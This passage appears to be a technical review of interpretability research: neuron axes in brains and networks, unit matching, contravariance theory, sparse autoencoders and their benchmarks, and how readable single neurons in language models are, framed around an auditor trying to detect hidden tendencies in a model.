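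An axis explained the responses of only a small, non-significant share of the neurons. A neuron with an axis fires more as hair gets longer, for example, whereas a neuron with a region might fire only for medium-length hair. A straight-line fit could miss the second neuron altogether, and the neural alignment score would then ignore it.

The regions did generalise to new faces, including those of strangers, so a unit can have a stable description without having an axis. Naming what the faces in a region have in common is harder. Cao and colleagues sorted 62 neurons that each responded to several celebrities. Visual likeness alone explained 16, conceptual association alone (as between Bill and Hillary Clinton) explained 6, both applied to 21, and neither to 19. The patients' own ratings of likeness and association had an average correlation of 0.40, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

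These findings are consistent with the macaque result, because the amygdala and hippocampus process a face after the face patches do. But they suggest that a code of readable axes may not last beyond the visual areas, and language models have no obvious counterpart to a face patch.

### Matching networks unit by unit

To find out whether networks other than β-VAEs share axes, researchers need a way to compare two sets of units that may differ in number. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, treat this as a transport problem. Show both networks the same pictures, and let $x_i$ and $y_j$ be the lists of responses of unit $i$ in one network and unit $j$ in the other. The distance is

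$$d = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of unit $i$ assigned to unit $j$. With $N_x$ units in one network and $N_y$ in the other, each unit on the first side has $1/N_x$ to give away, and each on the second must receive exactly $1/N_y$. If we scale every unit's responses to have mean 0 and length 1, then $d^2 = 2-2s$, where $s$ is the average correlation under the best assignment.

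Suppose the first network has two units and the second has three, with these correlations:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The best plan sends 1/3 of the total from A to 1, 1/6 from A to 2, 1/6 from B to 2, and 1/3 from B to 3. The score is 0.30 + 0.13 + 0.03 + 0.23 = 0.70, and the distance is about 0.77. Taking each unit's best partner would give (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, but that method inflates the score for large networks because a layer with enough units will contain a good partner for almost any unit.

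Reordering the units leaves the distance unchanged, but rotating them generally changes it. Khosla and Williams used this to test whether networks share axes or only the space the axes span. They gradually rotated the responses of one of two trained image classifiers towards a random set of axes, recomputing the score between the two networks along the way. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should not have changed the score systematically.

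The match was best with the original units and got steadily worse as the rotation increased. This held in early and late layers for networks of one design (ResNet20) trained from different random starts. It also held between two designs, and between networks trained on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. The gradual rotation is a gentler control than the random mixtures in the 2021 study. None of these classifiers was trained with β-VAE's penalty, so shared axes evidently don't depend on it.

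However, shared axes are not necessarily interpretable. Khosla and Williams say that, as far as they can tell, most hidden units are not semantically meaningful. They also say that the alignment is above chance but far from exact.

The most likely cause is the privileged basis that a nonlinearity creates. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* considers another explanation, that brains have cells for faces and food because these matter to people. It points out that artificial networks also develop neurons selective for particular classes, although they have no information about what those classes mean to people. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask whether the tuning of biological neurons is arbitrary.

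### Why a hard task might force shared axes

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives the best argument for extending the face-cell result to AI. It starts from Cao and Yamins's informal idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions must have more in common, and turns this idea into theorems about single units.

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations, taken before the nonlinearity, into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other. Neuroscientists usually test for something like weak alignment, which normally gives no information about single units. The first theorem is that when two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every unit they use for the task is strongly aligned at the earlier layer.

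The reason is easiest to see with age, $a$, and width, $w$, and the nonlinearity called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Network A has units for $a$ and $w$, and network B has units for $a+w$ and $a-w$. Before the nonlinearity they are weakly aligned. Now hold $w$ at 2 and let $a$ take the values −1, 0 and 1. After the nonlinearity, A's age unit gives

$$0,\; 0,\; 1,$$

while B's two units give

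$$1,\; 2,\; 3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0,\; 0,\; 0.$$

Any weighted sum of B's units, plus a constant, changes by equal steps here, so it can't reproduce the bend in A's output. If A's next layer uses the age unit, B's next layer therefore can't match it linearly. Two networks that match linearly at both layers must bend in the same places, and so must have the same units.

How many units the theorem covers depends on the task. Let $d$ be the number of units in A's layer, and let $m$ be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture could do the task as well. Then

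$$\text{fraction of A's units matched} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a layer has 3,072 units and the task needs at least 2,000 of them, at least 65% of the units must have exact partners. If the task needs only 300, the minimum falls to about 10%.

Weak alignment at every layer is a lot to assume. A second set of theorems requires agreement only at the end of the network, provided that the layers are minimal (roughly, that they contain no redundant units). The units one layer back must then match, which forces a match in the layer before that, and so on. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". It fails only in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible parameters.

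The argument is strong for language models because predicting text is about as hard and broad as tasks get. Two models that predicted the same text equally well, and nearly perfectly, would have to give nearly the same probabilities for the next token, so they would agree at the output. The theory also covers transformers. It predicts privileged axes in the MLP neurons and matching structure in attention, but none in the residual stream, where only weak alignment carries through. That could explain why an earlier search of vision transformers' residual streams found no shared axes.

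Evidence from brains also supports this. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should be judged against how well one animal's brain predicts another's. On common tests of macaque inferotemporal cortex, models already reach about 90% of that level. If both brains and networks are close to minimal, the theorems suggest that the resemblance should extend to single units. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are close to minimal because evolution favours saving energy.

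On this view, a hard enough task would have produced the same axes without β-VAE's penalty. That would repair the weakest step in the inference from β-VAE to auditing, the claim that systems that learn well develop units like a brain's.

### Does a frontier language model meet the conditions?

| What the theorems need | What we know about frontier language models |
|---|---|
| The same task | Companies use different text and different later training |
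| A task that needs most of the units | Plausible, but not measured |
| No redundant units | Not measured |
| Near-exact agreement at the output | Only approximate |
| Ordinary parameters, outside the exceptional set | No known reason to doubt it, but no proof |

The second row is the most important. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger models keep predicting text better, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. They conclude that $m/d$ is "often not tiny" in real networks and may be moderate or high. But a larger model can improve without needing most of the units in any one layer. They acknowledge that estimating the ratio would take experiments, such as removing units or retraining with narrower layers.

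The approximate agreement at the output may be just as serious a problem. In the version of zippering that allows for error, each step back through the network can multiply the mismatch by some constant, and the bound depends on the square of the product of these constants. If the constant were 1.1 at every step, sixty steps would multiply the squared error by about 90,000. The bound would then be too loose to be useful unless the two models' outputs were almost identical. The true constants could be smaller, but the paper doesn't calculate them.

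Existing comparisons of language models mostly support weak alignment. In their review, Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of several dozen open-weight models, which found that layers at similar relative depths had similar overall geometry. They also cite a 2020 study of older language models, which found that different architectures could have similar representations as a whole even though their individual neurons differed. We would expect weak alignment without strong alignment if the conditions fail.

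VGG-Face is also a problem for the theory, since it had learned a hard task and still matched macaque neurons less well than the β-VAEs did. A defender of the theory could reply that VGG-Face isn't minimal, or that identifying celebrities isn't the task that shaped a monkey's visual system. Both replies are reasonable, but they would also apply to a language model, so the theory would no longer imply that its units should match those of another system.

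### Mixed selectivity

Even if the theorems applied in full, they would show only that two models have the same units, which could still be unreadable. One reason to expect this is that neurons in brain areas concerned with navigation and decisions often respond to combinations of sensory or task variables, a property called mixed selectivity. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made the best-known case for its usefulness in 2013, with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. The mixed responses gave the population's activity many dimensions, and that number dropped when the monkeys made mistakes.

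A small example shows why mixing helps. Suppose a monkey sees a picture, $x$, which is either 1 or −1, and follows a rule, $r$, which is also 1 or −1. It should look right when the two agree and left when they differ, so the correct answer is the product $xr$. A downstream cell that takes a weighted sum of a pure picture unit and a pure rule unit computes

$$\alpha x + \gamma r + b.$$

Its outputs for the two cases where $x$ and $r$ agree add up to $2b$, and so do its outputs for the two cases where they differ. The correct totals are 2 and −2, so no choice of weights works. Adding a unit that responds to the product $xr$ makes the problem trivial.

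A single unit for $xr$ is fairly easy to describe once we know the picture and the rule. But real mixed neurons combine their variables in many different ways, and a language model deals with far more variables than a monkey does in a memory task. Such mixing is also compatible with the contravariance theorems, since networks use units that combine variables nonlinearly for hard tasks. Two language models could therefore converge on the same neurons, and an auditor could find the same puzzling mixtures in both.

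## From β-VAE to sparse autoencoders on language models

An auditor who can't interpret a language model's neurons because each mixes several features might still be able to separate those features with an autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues designed β-VAE to give each factor of variation its own unit, but the method suits images of faces much better than text.

Every face has an age and a hair length, so a β-VAE for faces can use a few units that always carry a value. But most concepts are absent from most text. Very few sentences cite a Supreme Court case, for example. If a β-VAE had one unit for each of 10,000 such concepts, a unit that precisely signaled "absent", with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, would have a KL penalty of about 1.81 nats. The total for 10,000 of them would be about 18,000 nats for every token. The units could avoid the penalty by reverting to pure noise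 whenever their concepts were absent, but the decoder would then receive a few meaningful numbers mixed in with thousands of random ones. A model of text therefore needs many units that are usually zero, and a penalty that doesn't apply to a unit when it is zero.

β-VAE's penalty also acts on a network while it learns, whereas an auditor receives a finished model. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, make this distinction between disentanglement research, which learns a representation from scratch, and interpretability, which looks for a simpler account of a network that somebody has already trained. A β-VAE trained on the text itself might find the factors behind the text, but it would reveal nothing about the model. The auditor has to train the autoencoder on the model's activations.

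### More concepts than neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, a still disputed hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) describes a version in which unrelated concepts have almost perpendicular directions.

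Two neurons and three concepts are enough to show how this works. Suppose the directions are

$$\text{cooking} = (0.87,\, 0.5), \quad \text{tax law} = (-0.87,\, 0.5), \quad \text{football} = (0,\, -1),$$

each at 120° to the other two. The second neuron has the same activation, 0.5, for cooking and for tax law, so neither name fits it. But the pair of neurons still distinguishes the three concepts. To measure how much of a concept is present, we multiply the activations by the concept's direction, number by number, and add the results. A text about cooking gives 1 for cooking and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves only cooking.

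This works only if few concepts occur together. A text about all three has the activations (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. The directions also interfere with each other, so if an auditor pushes the activations by 2 along the cooking direction, the measurements for tax law and football both fall by 1.

### The two objectives side by side

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from a large sample of activations. In the standard design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set it out, an activation vector $x$ goes through two steps:

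$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D h + b_D.$$

The entries of $h$ are the activations of the features, which far outnumber the entries of $x$. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations. The columns of $W_D$ keep a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction. *L-VAE* (2025) writes β-VAE's objective in the same form, as a loss to minimise:

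$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta\text{-VAE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\ln p(x|z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction terms are close relatives. If a β-VAE's decoder assumes Gaussian noise with variance $v$, then $-\ln p(x|z)$ is $\|x-\hat x\|^2/2v$ plus a constant. Most of the difference is in the penalties and what they act on:

| | β-VAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pictures | Activations of a finished model |
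| Number of units | Far fewer than the numbers in the input | Far more |
| Value of a unit | A random draw around a mean | A fixed number, zero or positive |
| Decoder | A network with several layers | A weighted sum of directions |
| Free state of a unit | Pure noise | Exactly zero |
| Source of the axes | Diagonal posterior and independent prior | The sparsity penalty |

In the three-concept example, the directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both reconstruct a text about cooking perfectly. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, in which only cooking is active. The penalty is also lower for some axes than for others. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of the entries from 1 to 1.41. β-VAE's Gaussian prior does not change under such a rotation.

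A popular variant, the TopK SAE, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

Sparsity has its own drawback, which Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption. A text about a pig is also about a mammal, so it should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the mammal direction to the "pig" feature and leaving the "mammal" feature at zero for pigs. Absorption can therefore produce a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" because it activates on 95% of the words that start with S, but that fails to activate on the other 5% for no apparent reason. An auditor's "loyalty" feature could have the same kind of gap, and the auditor would not find it by looking at examples that activate the feature.

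### Putting the β-VAE penalty into an SAE

Baker and Li (2025) tried to combine the two methods directly in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. Their variational SAE, or vSAE, replaces each feature's activation with a random draw, $z_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus β times the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. They expected the noise to turn each feature from a point into a small region, so that features would push one another apart and become better organised.

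Baker and Li trained the vSAE on activations from the first layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, while it processed TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories. The dictionary (the full set of features) had 2,048 entries, and training ran for 20,000 steps. Because the KL term alone did not make the features sparse, they added the TopK rule, with $k$ set to 64, 128, 256 or 512, and compared the result with an ordinary TopK SAE.

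The formula explains why the KL term failed to produce sparsity. Baker and Li fixed every standard deviation at 1, which reduces the cost of a feature to

$$\tfrac12(\mu^2 + 1 - 1 - \ln 1) = \tfrac12\mu^2.$$

This favours spreading a concept across features. If two features have the same direction, an activation of 4 in one gives a penalty of 8, while an activation of 2 in each gives a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. The ordinary SAE penalty is the same in both cases.

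The mechanism that aligns a β-VAE's units with single factors works only if some units are more precise than others, so fixing the standard deviations also disables it. Any preferred axes in the vSAE must therefore come from the TopK rule. The experiment effectively tests β-VAE's penalty without the mechanism that contributes most to making its units readable.

The results were mixed:

| Test | Result |
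|---|---|
| Pythia's text prediction using the reconstructed activations | SAE better throughout |
| Share of variance reconstructed | SAE slightly better, equal at $k$ = 256 |
| Cosine similarity between original and reconstruction | vSAE slightly better |
| Dead features, which never activate | Far more in the vSAE |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | vSAE better |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | vSAE has the higher peak |
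| Features examined by eye | No large difference |

In one count, 1,227 vSAE features were active, compared with 6,970 for the SAE. The dictionary has only 2,048 features, so the count must come from other, larger models, but the gap is still large. Baker and Li attribute it to the KL term, which shrinks every feature, including those that TopK leaves out of the reconstruction.

The noise probably contributes too. Suppose 20 of the 2,048 features have a mean of 2 for some token and the rest have a mean of 0. After noise is added, about 46 of the zero-mean features will exceed 2, and about half of the 20 will fall below it. With $k$ = 64, most of the selected features would then be selected by chance. A feature needs a mean well above the noise to be selected reliably, but the KL term penalises large means heavily.

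Baker and Li also made two-dimensional maps of the features, and the vSAE's features looked more evenly spread. But such maps distort distances, and the clusters had almost the same range of sizes for both models. In the abstract, Baker and Li conclude that naively applying variational methods does not improve the organisation or interpretability of features, but in the final section they say that the experiment confirmed their hypothesis while producing unacceptably many dead features. The evidence for the more favourable conclusion comes mostly from SCR and TPP.

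### Can the benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Both tests belong to SAEBench, a set of eight evaluations that Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 SAEs. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. TPP switches off the features associated with one class and checks whether the classifier for that class loses more accuracy than the classifiers for other classes.

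*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated SAE benchmarks, partly by creating artificial activations from 16,384 known features, training 35 SAEs on them, and building a perfect SAE directly from the true features. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. When SCR switched off 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.31 at 50 features and −0.64 at 500. TPP's standard score had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions, and on a real language model its scores at 50 or more features fell as training went on.

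This undermines the best evidence for the vSAE, whose scores on both tests peaked when SAEBench switched off about 64 features. Chanin found that a higher SCR score in that range tends to indicate a worse SAE. Chanin did not test vSAEs, so their features could still be more independent, but we can't conclude that from these scores.

Other tests were more reliable. The best was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the original five. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a labelled concept on a handful of features. Repeating this test on the same SAE changed the score by about 0.2%, compared with 23% for one setting of TPP. But when Chanin trained four very similar SAE designs from three seeds each, only seven of 34 metrics could confidently distinguish differences between the designs from random variation. The metrics' rankings of the designs were also almost unrelated,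 with an average correlation of 0.08. Measures of disentanglement had a similar problem in the β-VAE literature.

### Different seeds, different features

Random seeds have a large effect on SAEs, as they do on β-VAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then found the best one-to-one pairing of features between the two SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

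Only 42% of the features were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs increased the share of features that had a match, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One tracked abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1. An auditor using only the second SAE would not have found the citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete or universal list of the features the model uses.

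The overlap increased with longer training and was higher for SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement for smaller dictionaries trained with the ordinary penalty. But the overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, and a frontier model presumably needs a large one.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already preserved most of the language model's predictive ability. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the 5-million-token SAE's features strictly matched features of the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. Automatically written feature descriptions sometimes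 scored higher with less data, so readable features are not necessarily reproducible.

Some of the instability comes from the old problem of rotated axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this with artificial data containing 100 true features. Eighty had directions spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost perfectly across seeds, but the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because different runs found the plane but divided it differently. Ghosh and colleagues note that unstable features carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction, but a rarely active loyalty would also carry little of that signal.

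### Making SAEs identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) connect this instability to the impossibility result for disentanglement. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. Runs could meet this definition by agreeing on features that mean nothing to a person.

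A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and a TopK SAE can use only two of them at a time. It can reconstruct the activation (2, 1) as 2 of the first plus 1 of the second, or as 1 of the first plus 1.41 of the third. Both codes are equally sparse and, apart from rounding, exact. Two auditors using this dictionary could therefore disagree about which concepts are present.

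Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three ways. They allowed negative activations, so that one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. They penalised overlap between features that occur together. In one version, they replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. They prove that codes are nearly unique if the reconstruction is good, features that occur together are distinct enough, and the data contain varied combinations of features.

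On artificial data with random directions, the full method raised agreement between two runs from 0.11, the score for an ordinary TopK SAE, to 0.997. Agreement is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. On activations from Pythia-160M, the full method scored 0.375, slightly below the ordinary SAE's 0.398. Allowing negative activations, without the other changes, gave the best result, 0.631. Each SAE used 40 features at a time, so two runs shared roughly 22 of the 40 with the full method, 23 with the ordinary SAE and 31 with negative activations as the only change.

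The full method had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, but its codes were the least stable. Nelson and colleagues infer that the encoder is expressive enough and that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, because training settles on different solutions from different starting points.

### Years, weekdays and other curved concepts

Even a perfectly stable SAE would represent each concept as a direction, but some concepts don't fit a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the days of the week form a loop and colours form a curved surface, shapes they call manifolds. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's answers smoothly, which is good evidence that the model uses the loop.

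If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, two coordinates can locate any of them. An SAE could represent the plane of the circle with a small group of features shared by all the days, or it could give each day its own feature, much as some neurons in the human amygdala respond to one region of a map of faces. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping features each covered part of a shape, and reconstructing the shape well took considerably more features than it had dimensions.

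Most SAEs represented calendar years with some features that tracked the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone reading a last-digit feature alone might label it "1987" after a few examples, even though it is also active for 1997. β-VAE had a milder version of this problem on dSprites, where it used two units to represent rotation.

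Bhalla and colleagues suggest reading groups of features instead. They fitted a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude one another, after accounting for how often each is active. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and revealed a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

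### Changing one concept without changing others

Ordinary text has no known factors to test against, so Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar that labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By the DCI measures, most features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy.

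They then steered the models, setting the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its maximum activation in the training data. To measure how specific the effect was, they used

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{changes in unrelated concepts}|}.$$

For ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.25 when concepts were only weakly correlated in the training sentences, which means the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. Each target had seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense", so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended one. The best average for any design was 0.84. A feature can therefore track one concept almost exclusively and still change several when someone increases its activation.

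This test steered at five times the maximum, which is far outside anything that occurred in training, so gentler steering might have fewer side effects. The side effects were also predictable, since steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

Miller and colleagues tried to reduce interference by making the features' directions closer to perpendicular. They proved an upper limit on the error that steering causes, and this limit falls as the directions overlap less. They then trained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the language model around it. In one test, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua". The model rewrote a word problem about Mike's letters to be about Aquaman and still got the right answer. Stronger penalties made such swaps cleaner without harming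 performance on mathematics problems. However, the fine-tuned model is no longer the one an auditor set out to examine. Like β-VAE's penalty, this method would be most useful to a developer who applied it before release.

### DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and said it was "deprioritising SAE research". According to Chanin, the team's results on a safety-relevant detection task echoed findings from two other groups. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when labelled data were scarce or noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAE features worked less well than prompting or steering with a simple direction computed as the difference between average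 activations.

The weakness on shifted data is the most serious for an audit. One might have expected SAEs to help here, because a feature that captured the real concept should have carried over better than a classifier fitted to a few examples. Chanin cites an even more awkward result from Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs with random features could match trained ones on automatic descriptions, sparse probing and causal editing.

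Bhalla and colleagues reply that many of the negative results come from treating curved concepts as single directions. Two SAEs can divide the same curve differently and both be right, and turning up one feature pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it means giving up on reading a model one feature at a time. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov answer the criticism of steering more directly. They found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output, and that SAEs steer well if the researcher chooses the features that control the output. Their answer does not address the failures in detection.

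Another defence of SAEs is that these comparisons concern concepts researchers already had in mind. Mueller and colleagues also found that supervised classifiers usually beat SAEs, and recommend classifiers to anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. An auditor who suspects loyalty to a particular state can write examples of it and train a classifier. This doesn't work for tendencies the auditor hasn't thought of, but an SAE can at least reveal some candidates, as it did with measurement uncertainty in Llama.

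## Whether single neurons in language models are readable

SAEs became popular because researchers thought a language model's own neurons were too mixed up to read, and in 2023 there was good evidence for this. A project at OpenAI had GPT-4 briefly describe each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls the result in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as about 1.7% of neurons, by the project's most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

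Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in an October 2026 essay that this evidence was misleading. Three other studies from 2026 also found that neurons are more useful than most researchers had assumed. None of them used a model trained with a disentangling penalty.

### What a neuron reads and writes

The neuron in the earlier "Paris" example took one weighted sum of the residual stream and turned negative totals into zero. Newer models such as Llama and Qwen use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums. If $\mathbf r$ is the list of numbers that the MLP layer receives from the stream, the neuron's activation is

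$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf r)\times(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf r), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The first sum acts as a gate. When it is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so a second sum of 2 produces an activation of 5.7, and a second sum of −2 produces −5.7. When the first sum is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the activation is close to zero for either second sum.

The neuron then adds $h\mathbf w$ to the stream, where $\mathbf w$ is a list of numbers fixed in training. A positive activation adds a multiple of $\mathbf w$ and a negative one subtracts it, so one neuron can have two quite different effects. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron's positive and negative sides, or "poles", separately.

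The nonlinearity makes the neurons a privileged basis because it acts on each of them separately. If two simple neurons have totals of 1 and −1, a nonlinearity that turns negative totals into zero gives (1, 0). If an engineer first rotates the totals by 45°, replacing them with their sum and difference divided by √2, they become (0, 1.41). The nonlinearity doesn't change these numbers, since neither is negative, so undoing the rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation has changed what the network computes, and the engineer can't correct this by adjusting the weights on either side.

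The MLP layer's output, the sum of $h\mathbf w$ over all its neurons, has no privileged basis, and neither does the residual stream it feeds into. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs often used the numbers in that output as the "neurons". Those comparisons therefore tested axes that the architecture gives no reason to expect to be interpretable.

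A privileged basis encourages features to align with individual neurons, but a person may not be able to name those features. Khosla and Williams found shared axes in image classifiers whose units mostly had no obvious meaning.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Some sentences had another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested those neurons on 40 other pairs.

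To choose the neurons, they took the difference in each neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair and multiplied it by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the choice of verb. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, called the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb form. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

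where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when every neuron is at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.8, and $m_{\text{none}}$ is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit at its averages and everything else working normally. It should be close to 0, since otherwise some other part of the model can do the job too.

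About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, counting a neuron twice if it matters at two words in a sentence. Circuits built from the numbers in the MLP output had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons. SAE features had a small advantage over neurons under an older method of estimating each unit's effect, but the advantage disappeared under a better method.

This is strong evidence that the 200 neurons play a causal role, but only in the narrow choice between singular and plural. The other neurons stay at their averages, so they still supply whatever the sentences have in common, and the 200 only have to supply the difference. The result is also little evidence that the neurons are readable, because a neuron can be essential to grammar without having a description people would understand.

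A second experiment, on the chat version of the model, comes closer to readability. Arora and colleagues asked it two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, their method found 257 important neurons. An earlier project had automatically generated descriptions of the neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers could change the model's top answer by strengthening or weakening any group except "state".

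One neuron in the "say a capital" group had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the dataset. So the description, which a different method had produced in advance, correctly suggested what the neuron does.

But the 23 neurons were chosen by hand as the most readable 9% of the circuit, and some of their descriptions still fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". An auditor who read those descriptions without knowing the question would probably not have guessed what part the neurons played in the answer.

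### How many jobs one neuron has

Cammarata's essay makes the broadest claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related uses. Around 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

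The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things. The 2023 figure required a description to predict how strongly a neuron activates, while the newer one depends on whether someone looking at the neuron's activations judges that they belong together. Models and tools have improved a great deal since GPT-2, but some of the increase must come from the change in measure.

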